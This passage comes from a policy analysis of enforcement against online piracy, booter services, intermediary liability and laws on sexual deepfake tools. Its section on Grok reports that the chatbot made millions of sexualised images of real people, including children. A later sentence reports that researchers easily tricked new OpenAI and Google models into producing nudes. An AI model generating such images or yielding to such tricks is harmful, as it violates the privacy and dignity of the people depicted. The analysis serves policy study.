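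France has since made blocking faster. Since 2022 Arcom has been able to extend a court's order to copies of a blocked site without a new court case, and providers have blocked more than 13,000 domain names. Between 2021 and 2025 the audience for illegal streaming, downloading and file sharing fell by 35%, from 11.7 million people to 7.6 million. Without a comparison country, it is unclear how much of that fall was due to blocking, and some of the audience has probably moved to other illegal services. About 11% of French internet users now say they use illegal internet television subscriptions, and two-thirds of them started within the past three years.

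Arcom is unusual in publishing its costs. In 2024 it spent €670,000 on blocking illegal sports broadcasts and requested 3,794 blocks, or about €177 per request. Its warning system cost €1.33 million and sends prosecutors about 1,400 cases a year, or €950 per case. Neither figure includes court costs, and the blocking figure also excludes anti-piracy spending by internet providers and copyright holders, which together runs into the millions.

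### Arrests, advertisements and takedowns in the market for cyberattacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. Buying or selling them is a crime in many countries, and police have tried punishing sellers, seizing their sites and warning potential buyers.

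*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) measured the effects using five years of attack records and booters' self-reported totals. It found no consistent effect from highly publicised court cases. When police closed a single booter, attacks fell significantly but soon recovered.

Attacks fell for longer after broader disruption. In 2016 the discussion site HackForums closed the section where many booters advertised, and attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks without any police seizures. Payment firms have similar power over booters. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter sites and prosecutors charged several people, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

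Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that buying an attack was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. This is encouraging evidence for a measure that involved no arrests, but it is indirect because the advertisements reached buyers in Britain, while the records show the locations of victims, not buyers.

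Police in several countries then carried out a larger operation, seizing booter sites in December 2022 and May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) found that more than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, typically within a day, and that every site seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The revived sites had lost 80–90% of their visitors, but global attacks fell by only 20–40% after the first wave, for about six weeks at most, and the second wave had hardly any effect. Many customers had presumably moved to booters that the police had missed.

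Aguiar and colleagues cite research showing that international police cooperation reduces cybercrime but diverts attacks to countries that do not take part.

### The interventions side by side

| Intervention | Target | Effect | Duration | Displacement | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish law, 2009 | Users | Traffic −16%, music sales +36% | About six months | Not measured | Unknown |
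| French warnings, from 2009 | Users | iTunes sales +22–25% | At least two years | Some users moved to unmonitored methods | €82 million in ten years |
| Closure of kino.to, 2011 | Operators | Its users' piracy −27%, all German piracy −4.5% | Strongest for five weeks | Rival and new sites | Unknown |
| UK block of one site, 2012 | Operator | Small fall in piracy | Unknown | Other piracy sites, VPNs | Unknown |
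| UK block of 19 sites, 2013 | Operators | Piracy fell, paid streaming rose | At least three months | VPNs | Unknown |
| UK block of 53 sites, 2014 | Operators | Piracy fell, lawful subscription use +7–12% | At least three months | Not known | Unknown |
| French site blocking, from 2022 | Operators | Illegal audience −35%, no comparison group | Continuing | Probably illegal television subscriptions | About €0.8 million in 2024 |
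| Sentences for booter operators | Operators | No consistent effect | None | Not measured | Unknown |
| Closure of single booters | Operators | Attacks fell | Short | Not measured | Unknown |
| UK search advertisements, 2017–18 | Users | Attacks on UK targets stopped growing | At least during the campaign | Not measured | Unknown |
| FBI seizure of 15 booters, 2018 | Operators | Attacks down by about a third | At least ten weeks | Not measured | Unknown |
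| Global seizures, December 2022 | Operators | Attacks down 20–40% | At most six weeks | Most seized sites reopened | Unknown |
| Global seizures, May 2023 | Operators | Little or none | None | All seized sites reopened | Unknown |

Only the French measures have a known public cost, so nobody can rank the two approaches by cost per offence prevented, as RAND tried to do for cocaine. Their effects are also measured in different units, so a 36% rise in music sales can't usefully be compared in size with a one-third fall in attacks. The safest comparisons are of how long each effect lasted and where the activity went.

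### Why some effects lasted longer

Pursuing users and pursuing operators each had some effects that faded within weeks or months. Results depended more on whether people believed they might be caught, how many sellers disappeared at once, and whether a lawful alternative existed than on which group was pursued.

The first of these matters most for measures against users. Swedes changed their behaviour when the law took effect and changed back when little enforcement followed. French file sharers have just as little to fear. Courts and prosecutors reported 999 outcomes to Arcom in 2024, nearly half of which were financial penalties. With 1.3 million file-sharing users, that is about one penalty for every 2,600 people. Even if every penalty had been the maximum €1,500 fine for failing to secure a connection, the expected fine would be less than 60 cents per user a year.

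A law can still influence people who are unsure whether something is illegal. In a German survey, only 39% of people found it easy to judge whether a film service was lawful. The British advertisements may have done better than distant court cases because they reached buyers while they were looking for a seller. Telling people about the law is cheap, but it is less useful with those who already know it.

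Measures against operators work better when they remove many sellers at once. Blocking 19 sites did more than blocking one, and the FBI's 15 seizures did more than single closures. Closing many booters at once was not enough in 2022 and 2023, however, because reopening one took a day or two and police did not keep the revived sites closed. The French system addresses this problem by adding copies to a blocking order as they appear, but it needs permanent staff and the cooperation of internet providers.

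Lawful substitutes help explain why British users started paying and German users did not. When police closed kino.to in 2011, Netflix had not yet reached Europe, and it did not open in Germany until 2014. In the Netherlands, music piracy fell from 35% to 23% between 2008 and 2012, while video piracy rose from 11% to 18%. The researchers attributed the difference to the price and availability of lawful services. Quintais and Poort (2019) go further in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, arguing that markets, rather than enforcement, drive down infringement. The British results suggest that markets and enforcement work together, since lawful services were available before the 2013 blocks but blocking still moved people to them.

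Some AI misuse has no lawful substitute. A person who wants a cartoon in a particular style may accept a licensed image tool, but no lawful service can sell a fake nude of a classmate or a working scam. Enforcement against such misuse has to make people give up altogether, as it does with booters. Search advertisements explaining the law are worth testing against nudification tools, whose customers, like those of booters, find them by searching. This is particularly so where creating fake nudes has only recently become a crime.

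## Liability for payment firms, hosts, platforms and other intermediaries

The booters that police seized could reopen quickly because a new web address costs only a few dollars. A booter that wants paying customers also needs a hosting company, a place to advertise and a way to take payment, and some of these are much harder to replace. Legislators can put pressure on these suppliers by making them liable for some of what their customers do.

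Intermediaries are attractive defendants partly because a handful of firms dominate card payments, cloud computing and app distribution, so a government can reach most of each market through them. These firms also have known addresses and enough money to pay damages, unlike anonymous users or the operators of small websites. Curl and Rozenshtein describe online marketplaces, social networks and similar platforms as "the last major chokepoint before harm occurs". A language model might explain how to make a poison, but the user would still have to buy the ingredients.

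### Closing sellers' card accounts

A card payment passes from the buyer's bank to the seller's bank through a network such as Visa. The seller's bank has to cover refunds if the seller disappears, so it commonly holds back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months. If the bank closes the seller's account, the seller may lose that money too.

In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied what happens when banks close the accounts of websites that sell unlicensed medicines and counterfeit software. For a 2011 study, the team had placed 76 orders with sites that advertised through spam. Three banks took the payments for the sites behind more than 95% of the spam emails in that study. The sellers could replace a blocked web address within minutes, but finding a new bank could take weeks.

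In late 2011 brand owners began to exploit this weakness. They bought something from a site, the card network traced the payment to the seller's bank, and the bank had to act or risk a fine. Over two years, McCoy and colleagues placed 429 successful orders with 40 sales programmes, each supplying many websites, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. Whenever a programme stopped using a card account, the researchers looked at what happened to their next order.

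| Next order after an account fell out of use | Accounts without a complaint | Accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 of 185 (36%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 of 185 (45%) | 33 of 48 (69%) |
| Failed | 34 of 185 (18%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |

Sellers changed banks far more often after a complaint, but overall their orders failed only slightly more often. Among software sellers, 38% of orders failed after a complaint, compared with 18% otherwise. Among pharmacies, 13% failed after a complaint and 18% otherwise, so complaints made pharmacies change banks but did not stop them from selling.

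The difference is probably due to how thoroughly the brand owners worked. Complaints against pharmacies were more scattered, while one software manufacturer pursued every programme and then every replacement account, until even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to accept such a programme. In late November 2011 one software programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such programmes had closed.

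Some caution is necessary because only 16 of the software accounts had received complaints, and one of the four banks that software sellers relied on collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons. A failed order may also mean only that the seller recognised the researchers.

The method costs a few tens of dollars per test purchase, not counting the staff time of brand owners, card networks and banks. The seller's account usually disappeared within a month, and the seller often stood to lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

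Sellers adapted. Only a brand's owner could complain about its sale, so two software programmes dropped the complaining manufacturer's products and kept selling everyone else's. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents from new customers to keep investigators out, but this also drove away real buyers. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

Other sellers hid what they sold. Card networks require a code for each seller's line of business, and in 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right code. Two years later, nearly 70% of the latest payments had the wrong code. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. By 2016, the processors serving these sellers had built systems to filter out test purchases and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators (McCoy 2016, talk).

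Sellers who lost card payments tried to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin, but those attempts had failed by 2012. Cryptocurrency is easier to use now, so a seller who loses card payments today has a better alternative.

### Lawful businesses caught by the controls

Card companies' treatment of online pharmacies shows how payment controls can punish honest sellers. According to the digital rights group EFF, card processors enforce a blanket ban on regulated pharmacies that sell prescription drugs online, including Canadian ones that require a prescription. Rogue pharmacies keep taking cards by lying about what their accounts are for. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a book chapter on programmes that cut off payments and advertising, warns that these programmes may target lawful websites by mistake or on purpose. Visa, MasterCard and PayPal have such large market shares that a wrongly excluded business may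 struggle to replace them.

An intermediary has little reason to defend a customer. Suppose a website earns $2 from a listing and would owe $1,000 if it kept the listing and a court found it unlawful. The site loses money on average by keeping any listing with more than a 0.2% chance of being unlawful. If it removes listings that each have a 1% chance of being unlawful, about 99 of every 100 it removes will be lawful. Craigslist similarly responded to FOSTA by closing its personals section, which included ordinary dating advertisements.

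Screening every transaction in advance can block far more lawful purchases than harmful ones. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the largest platforms handle billions of transactions, so even a low error rate affects millions of them. Suppose 1,000 purchases in a billion are harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It would stop 900 harmful purchases and about a million lawful ones.

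Customers can also move to a less careful firm, as many sex advertisers did after Backpage closed. Curl and Rozenshtein expect AI developers to do the same if American cloud companies impose heavy compliance requirements. They also worry that officials who can cut off a company's computing could use that power against firms the governing party dislikes.

### Bars and gun dealers

American law has long held some sellers liable for harm their customers later cause. Under dram shop laws in most states, a bar that serves someone who is drunk or underage can be liable if that person then injures others. If the customer was drunk, the victim has to show that the server knew or should have known it.

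Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, in *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*, reviewed eleven studies of making bars liable for harm caused by customers they serve. All six studies that measured alcohol-related road deaths found fewer where bars were liable, with reductions ranging from 3.7% to 11.3% and a median of 6.4%.

Most of the studies compared states over the same years, so they are not independent tests. A study of Texas is useful because it examined particular events, two widely publicised lawsuits that families of people killed in crashes brought against bars there in 1983 and 1984. Single-vehicle crashes at night fell by 6.6% after the first suit and by a further 5.3% after the second, compared with the 47 other contiguous states. Two other studies looked at binge drinking and found falls of 1.2% and 2.4%, small enough to be chance.

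The evidence for sending inspectors into bars is weaker. In a Michigan county, bars served fewer actors pretending to be drunk after police stepped up enforcement. In Washington State, sales to such actors rose 82.6% in the targeted bars relative to comparison bars, although fewer drivers arrested for drunk driving named the targeted bars as the place of their last drink. Survey research suggests that staff respond more to the threat of a lawsuit than to the level of police enforcement.

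Lawsuits against bars may be an expensive way to prevent crashes, but Rammohan and colleagues found no study of costs. Bar owners can insure against them, which may weaken the deterrent, though nobody has tested this. Many states have weakened the rule by capping damages or requiring more evidence. Medical Xpress (2013) reported on legal research that traced this erosion from 1989 to 2011. Most of the measured effects come from the older, stronger version of the law.

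Gun dealers are a similar case. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) evaluated undercover operations and lawsuits against dealers suspected of helping illegal buyers in three cities. It counted guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of retail sale. In Chicago, the flow of these guns fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). Detroit had a gradual fall, Gary had no significant change, and the comparison cities had no change at the time of the operations.

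After one Milwaukee gun store changed its sales policy, the flow of new trafficked guns to the city's criminals fell 44%. The number of crime guns that the store had recently sold fell 73%. If other dealers' sales to criminals stayed the same, the store had been supplying about 60% of the new trafficked guns. Pressure on dealers is likely to work best where the trade is that concentrated.

These counts cover only recently sold guns, so they do not show whether criminals switched to older or stolen ones, or whether shootings fell. *Everytown's Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower*, a page by a gun control advocacy group, cites a 2009 comparison of states with strong and weak oversight of dealers. States with strict rules may differ in other ways that affect trafficking. Since 2005 a federal law has protected gun sellers from most lawsuits over their customers' crimes.

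Bars and gun shops sell the dangerous product themselves, so in some ways they are more like the company that runs a chatbot than the firm that processes its card payments. They also meet the customer, and their duty is mostly to refuse a sale when there are warning signs. A bartender can hear slurred speech, but a cloud company knows little about its customers beyond their billing details, so the 6.4% figure is weak evidence of what liability for cloud companies would achieve.

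### Section 230 and text written by an AI

In the United States, Section 230 protects online services from lawsuits that would treat them as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the author but not the forum, even if the forum knew about the post and left it up. The protection does not extend to federal criminal law or intellectual property, and FOSTA added another exception.

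The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, so the dispute over AI is about who created the model's answer. A company can argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites, and that the user's question prompted the answer. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees in *AI and Liability* (2026), arguing that traditional search gives access to other people's words, whereas an AI summary rewrites them, which involves editorial discretion, as writing a newspaper article does.

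The company's argument that someone else provided the information is weakest when the model invents the falsehood. If a summary calls a musician a sex offender and no source contains that claim, it is hard to identify another provider. The argument is stronger when the model accurately repeats a false claim from a website, so courts may treat invented and repeated falsehoods differently.

A German court, which does not apply Section 230, ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for its AI search summaries. It rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. That figure assumes every search produces a summary, and most of the errors would be harmless. Even so, the ruling matters to Google because errors occur on such a large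 scale.

The dispute over whether Section 230 covers generated text makes little difference to most intermediaries. An app store that lists another company's chatbot and a cloud company that hosts it did not write the chatbot's answers, so both can claim protection either way. A search engine is an intermediary for the links it displays, but the deployer of the model that writes its summaries. Proposals to reform Section 230 could affect intermediaries more. Curl and Rozenshtein describe some that would remove protection only for material that a platform's algorithm promotes, and others that would protect only platforms with reasonable moderation.

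### Notice-and-action in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a hosting service is not liable for illegal material it does not know about. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the material or block access to it to keep this protection. Anyone can send the host an electronic notice that identifies the material and explains why it is illegal. The notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

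The Act also tries to limit wrongful removal. A host must give the uploader reasons for removing content, and all but the smallest platforms must offer a way to appeal. Platforms must temporarily stop handling notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones. Governments cannot require a host to monitor everything its customers store. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which gives it a strong incentive to have a working system, though not to judge each notice correctly.

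This procedure works better for a fake image at a known address than for a model. A moderator can look at the image, but a general-purpose image model may produce thousands of lawful pictures for each unlawful one, and nothing in the model's file is obviously illegal. A complaint that a chatbot invents facts about someone is also hard for its host to resolve, because the host can delete the whole service but cannot correct a sentence.

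In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that receive a complaint to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

### The Cox decision on copyright

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so American internet companies have had more reason to worry about piracy by their customers than libel. Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, for keeping customers who repeatedly shared music illegally. According to *Harness IP's The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs (2026)*, the music companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices and argued that Cox kept these customers to preserve its subscription revenue, while disconnecting customers who did not pay. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

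The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox on March 25, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it intended the infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, since people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

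Knowledge of infringement is therefore no longer enough to make a provider liable, however many notices it receives. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has a separate safe harbour for providers that meet conditions such as having a policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. *Perkins Coie's Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep meeting these conditions for extra protection. But ignoring notices now carries less legal risk, and some providers may decide that handling them costs too much.

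Under the Cox rule, copyright owners would struggle to hold a cloud company liable for infringing pictures that a customer's image generator makes, even after many complaints. A website that offers a model specifically to reproduce one studio's cartoons would be more exposed, because a court could find that service tailored to infringement. The decision concerns copyright, so it does not settle when an intermediary is liable for fraud, defamation or sexual images. Legislatures can still require intermediaries by statute to act on notice in those cases.

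### Duties for each kind of AI intermediary

One of Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability is that the gatekeeper can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. AI intermediaries differ a great deal in what they can detect.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it usually cannot see | Duty that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing site | The model file, its description, sample outputs and the uploader's account | What people do with a downloaded copy | Vet listings, then act on notice |
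| App store | The app, its advertising, its reviews and its developer | What each user requests | Vet listings, then act on notice |
| Search engine | Web pages, search terms and advertisers | What visitors do on the sites they reach | Act on notice and vet advertisements |
| Cloud host | The customer's account, payments and use of computing power | The content of the customer's conversations | Verify identity and act on notice |
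| Payment firm | The seller, its declared business, refunds and complaints | What the buyer received | Cut off payment after a verified complaint |

Model-sharing sites need to act early because removing a model does not delete the copies that people have already downloaded. A site could check descriptions and sample pictures before it publishes a model, and refuse one advertised as making nude pictures of a named actress. The site can't predict every use of a general-purpose model, and a duty to do so would probably make it refuse many useful ones. Some uploaders will avoid the checks by describing harmful models more discreetly, so the site would still need to act on notices about those.

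App stores are better placed to vet apps because they already review them before listing. Reviewers can install a photo-editing app and see whether it digitally undresses the person in a test picture. A developer can change what the app does after approval, so the store also has to investigate complaints.

A search engine can handle notices about particular websites more easily than a duty to judge every page on the internet. But it chooses which advertisements to sell, so the case for making it check those before they run is stronger. It can also show warnings to people looking for an illegal service, as Britain's National Crime Agency did with booters. Removing a link leaves the site online for anyone who knows the address.

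Cloud hosts have more power over harmful AI services than other intermediaries do, but less information about them. Cutting off a customer's computing can shut down a lawful company along with one harmful product, and routinely inspecting customers' servers could expose trade secrets. Since 2021 the US government has tried to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and Curl and Rozenshtein describe those requirements as in flux. Identity checks would help victims and police find the operator of a harmful service, even if the host never reads a conversation. The host should then have to act on a court order or a well-supported notice about a specific service, but not monitor every customer.

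Marketplaces that sell physical goods should have a separate duty because some serious misuse of AI requires materials or equipment. They could verify the identity of buyers of certain chemicals or laboratory equipment and report suspicious orders, as banks report suspicious transactions. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has proposed that AI agents carry something like a licence plate, so that a marketplace can look more closely when an agent orders sensitive goods. This would help less with criminals, who are the least likely to label their agents.

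These duties do little to address AI malfunctions. An app store cannot check whether a furniture shop's chatbot states the refund policy correctly, and a payment firm would learn of the problem only after customers complained.

Payment firms should act on a verified complaint about a seller and give the seller a chance to reply. The campaign against counterfeit software suggests that they also need to watch for replacement accounts, since closing pharmacies' accounts one at a time mostly moved the pharmacies to other banks. A nudification service that charges by card could be hurt more by losing its payment account than by losing its web address. But cutting off payment does not affect free tools, and a seller who accepts cryptocurrency can continue with fewer customers.

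## Sexual deepfake tools, where both making the tool and using it are crimes

Laws on nudification tools are the closest thing in AI to a direct test of whether to punish suppliers or users. The harm is deliberate, the dedicated tools have few lawful uses, and several governments have recently outlawed supplying them, using them, or both. England and Wales now punish people who make or supply such a tool and people who use one to make a picture, under separate offences that took effect less than five months apart. These laws are too new for a full evaluation, but one study measured what happened on other forums after an American law and the closure of a large deepfake site in 2025, and there are several measurements of the market from around the time the newer laws began.

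### British offences for users and for makers

Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The provision, *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*, is part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and also makes it an offence to request such an image, even if nobody makes it and wherever in the world the person who receives the request is. Someone who uploads a colleague's photograph to a foreign website to make such an image without consent therefore probably commits one of these offences, even though British police may be unable to reach the website's operator.

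Only magistrates can try these offences, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both. Prosecutors in England normally have six months from the date of a minor offence to start a case. Because a victim may not discover the image for a long time, legislators gave prosecutors six months from the day they have enough evidence, up to a limit of three years after the offence. A court can also treat the phone or computer that holds the image as property used in the crime and take it away. For a teenager or an office worker, losing a phone and having to explain why may be a more credible threat than prison.

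Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A "thing" can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence can apply to a downloadable model as well as a website. The prosecution only has to prove that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for this use, whatever the maker intended. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company directors who agreed to the offence or knowingly ignored it are guilty too.

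Defendants can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This works like a negligence rule, except that the defendant has to prove they took care and may go to prison if they can't. A site would struggle to prove this by having users tick a box saying they have consent. A reasonable person would probably not consider a general-purpose image model to be for making fake nudes, and if a court disagreed, the developer could cite the model's filters as evidence of reasonable steps.

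Internet services have more protection. A company that only transmits data commits no offence, and neither does a host that did not know it was storing a generator and removes it promptly after finding out. The operator of a site offering a generator, by contrast, is liable from the start.

The offence is weakest against foreigners. It applies to acts abroad only if the defendant is a British national, is a body formed under British law or has similar ties, so a foreign operator who stays abroad is unlikely to be prosecuted. Enforcement has also started slowly. The police received guidance, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect.

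### The European, American and South Korean laws

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on sexual deepfakes to the AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, describes its separate tests for providers and deployers. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images or sexual videos of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The same applies to a system meant for something else if it foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

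The recitals, which explain how to read the rules, list possible safeguards such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A service meant to produce intimate images must also be able to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

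The ban therefore mostly restricts supply. Private users are not deployers under the AI Act, so someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home appears to fall outside the ban. That person may still be guilty of a crime under national law, which varies by country.

Open-weight models were disputed while legislators were drafting the ban. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes, should not be liable when third parties misuse those systems. The final text partly reflects this position, since a provider's corrective measures are judged in light of how it released the system, including as open source. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards,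 counts as the maker of a new system and is responsible for it. This rule puts the duty on the party who created the danger, but that party may well be judgment-proof.

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-generated. It does not cover the tools used to make the images, or images that are kept private. The Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid complaint, a duty that began a year later. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reports that Britain now has a 48-hour deadline too, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

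South Korea has gone furthest in punishing people who obtain or view sexual deepfakes. In September 2024 its parliament made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch them, with a maximum of three years in prison. Police recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021 and 1,202 in 2024, and about four in five of the suspects they identified in 2024 were teenagers. The increase is weak evidence of the new offence's effect, because the offence applied only to the last few months of 2024. A special police campaign and heavy press coverage that autumn would also have raised the count even if the number of images had stayed the same. The suspects' ages are more informative, because a long maximum sentence is unlikely to deter a 15-year-old who has never heard of it, so warnings at school may matter more.

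| Law | Whom it targets | What it forbids | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean amendment | Viewers and holders | Possessing, buying or watching sexual deepfakes | 3 years in prison | Autumn 2024 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish images, and platforms | Publishing without consent, or failing to remove after a complaint | 2 years in prison for images of adults | May 2025 (platforms from May 2026) |
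| British creation and request offences | Users | Making or requesting a fake intimate image | 6 months in prison | February 2026 |
| British generator offence | Makers and suppliers | Making or supplying the tool | 3 years in prison | June 2026 |
| EU ban | Providers and professional users | Marketing the tool, or using it for this purpose | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | December 2026 |

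### Grok and the limits of blaming users

The episode that attracted most attention involved a large company, Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers users on Musk's social network, X. Around the beginning of 2026, people on X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. That total included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones.

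X blamed the users for their prompts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. That position looks much less convincing once the cost of enforcement is included, even though users were the least-cost avoiders, which seems to favour it. If each offender made ten images, there would have been 300,000 offenders in many countries, while one company could change the tool for all of them.

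On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A price discourages people who are merely curious, and payment records make the others easier to identify, but critics objected that the company would earn money from the remaining misuse. Within a week X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then, British regulators had opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month. Pressure on a single identifiable supplier changed the product in about two weeks, which no law against users could have done.

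*EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (Brussels Signal, 2026) reports that the EU agreed its ban in May, after worldwide outrage over Grok. Köver notes that the ban applies to general chatbots and image generators as well as to dedicated nudification tools, though it forbids only the part of the system that produces the illegal material. It would not have covered everything Grok made, because the recitals exclude partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A fake photograph of a colleague in a bikini, for example, would usually fall outside the ban.

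OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but Köver cites an October 2026 report that researchers had easily tricked new models from both companies into making nudes. Under the EU rules, each company's liability for such a failure would depend on whether its safeguards were adequate by the standards of the time and whether it corrected the misuse once it knew.

### Three forums after a large deepfake site closed

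On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already said he would sign. On 5 May one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes closed. Its operators said a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other forums.

The researchers collected posts from three forums over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the events. Two of the forums are devoted to pornography, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. The third is a large anonymous image board with a section where people ask others for sexual pictures. All three also have many sections of ordinary pornography. For each deepfake section, the researchers built a synthetic control from the ordinary sections on the same forum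 and measured the weekly gap between the two.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the law had affected it. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the match became after the events. The probability of the deepfake section ranking first out of 27 by chance would be one in 27, or 3.7%.

| Section and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | Probability by chance |
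|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 3.7% |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 3.7% |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 2.0% |
| Website B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 1.8% |
| Website B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 53.5% |
| Website B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 16.7% |
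| Image board, requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 10.0% |

The gains were large. The gain of 737 posts on Website A was nearly half of its deepfake section's weekly average of about 1,600 during the study. The gap on the image board was about a third of its request section's average volume. Newly active contributors are people who had not posted for two months, so some may be returning users.

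The results for Website B are mixed. The "fakes" section, whose label most clearly refers to real people, did not change significantly, and the fall in posts about celebrities could be due to chance. The significant increase was in the section for AI-generated pictures, which can also show people who do not exist, so some of it may be growth in AI pornography generally. Users may also have changed their labels, for example by avoiding "celebrities" after the law drew attention to it. The researchers accept that they cannot rule this out, because Website B lets users choose their own categories.

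The image board gives the most direct view of demand. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts and classed 86.1% as requests for fake explicit images of someone. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. The statistical evidence from the board is weaker because, with only ten sections to compare, the test cannot produce a p-value below 10%. The board was also offline from 14 to 25 April, which disrupted its normal pattern just before the House vote.

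### How much of the increase was displacement

The timing on Website A is a more serious difficulty, because posts in its deepfake section began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March and the gap was clear by mid-April, before the House vote or the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law. They also point to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. When they reran the analysis with the intervention starting on that date, the average gap was almost the same, at 763 posts a week. The increase therefore does not depend on the choice of date, but its cause remains unclear.

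The growth in deepfakes could also be due to better image and video generators, which were improving quickly in 2025 and would have increased the number of deepfakes even if Congress had done nothing. The synthetic control would miss this effect because it is built from sections of ordinary pornography, where it wouldn't show up. The study is therefore good evidence that deepfakes grew faster than other pornography on these forums, but much weaker evidence that the law or the closure caused that growth.

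The size of the closed site gives a rough check on how much of the growth could have been displacement. According to figures Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite, 1,880 people published 48,734 posts there over seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week. It also gained 111 newly active contributors a week, or about 2,560 over 23 weeks, more than had ever posted on the closed site.

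Much of the increase was therefore probably new activity rather than movement from the closed site, although the comparison is rough. The closed site was probably busier in its last year than on average, and some visitors who had never posted there may have started posting elsewhere. The same people can also count as newly active more than once. The study does not measure how much activity the closure removed, so it cannot be used to calculate a displacement rate like the 0.73 that Zeng and colleagues estimated for sex advertisements.

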